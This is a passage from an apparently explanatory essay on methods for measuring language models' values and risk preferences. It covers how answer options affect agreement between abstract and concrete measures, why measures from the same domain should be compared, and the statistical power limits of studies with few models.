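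The answer options can also affect how well two measures agree. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the ones they favoured in concrete dilemmas. Letting models answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions raised the correlation between the two for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas offered these options as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices were left. The study covered values such as truthfulness and privacy, but a comparison of lotteries and questionnaires could be just as sensitive to whether a model may decline to choose.

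It also seems fair to compare measures from the same area of life, since such pairs agreed better in the human data. Investment decisions should therefore be compared with financial lotteries, and triage decisions with questions about health. Disagreement between a financial lottery and a decision about a drone flight would be weak evidence against either measure.

The largest practical obstacle is having too few models to compare. A study needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between two instruments. It needs about 194 if the correlation is 0.2, the average among Frey and colleagues' questionnaires. With only six models, the agreement between the two instruments' rankings is statistically significant only if the rankings differ by at most two separate swaps of neighbouring models.

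As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run lotteries, questionnaires and the belief-to-decision method on the same models. The St. Petersburg study comes closest to allowing a comparison, since it includes five of Sun and colleagues' six models (all but Claude Sonnet 4.5). Someone with both sets of data could check whether the five models rank in the same order by bid as by area. The check would need the bids for the original game, because nearly every model gave the same answer in the shortened one. A perfect match would have a 1 in 120 probability of occurring by chance, but a partial match among five models would be very weak evidence.
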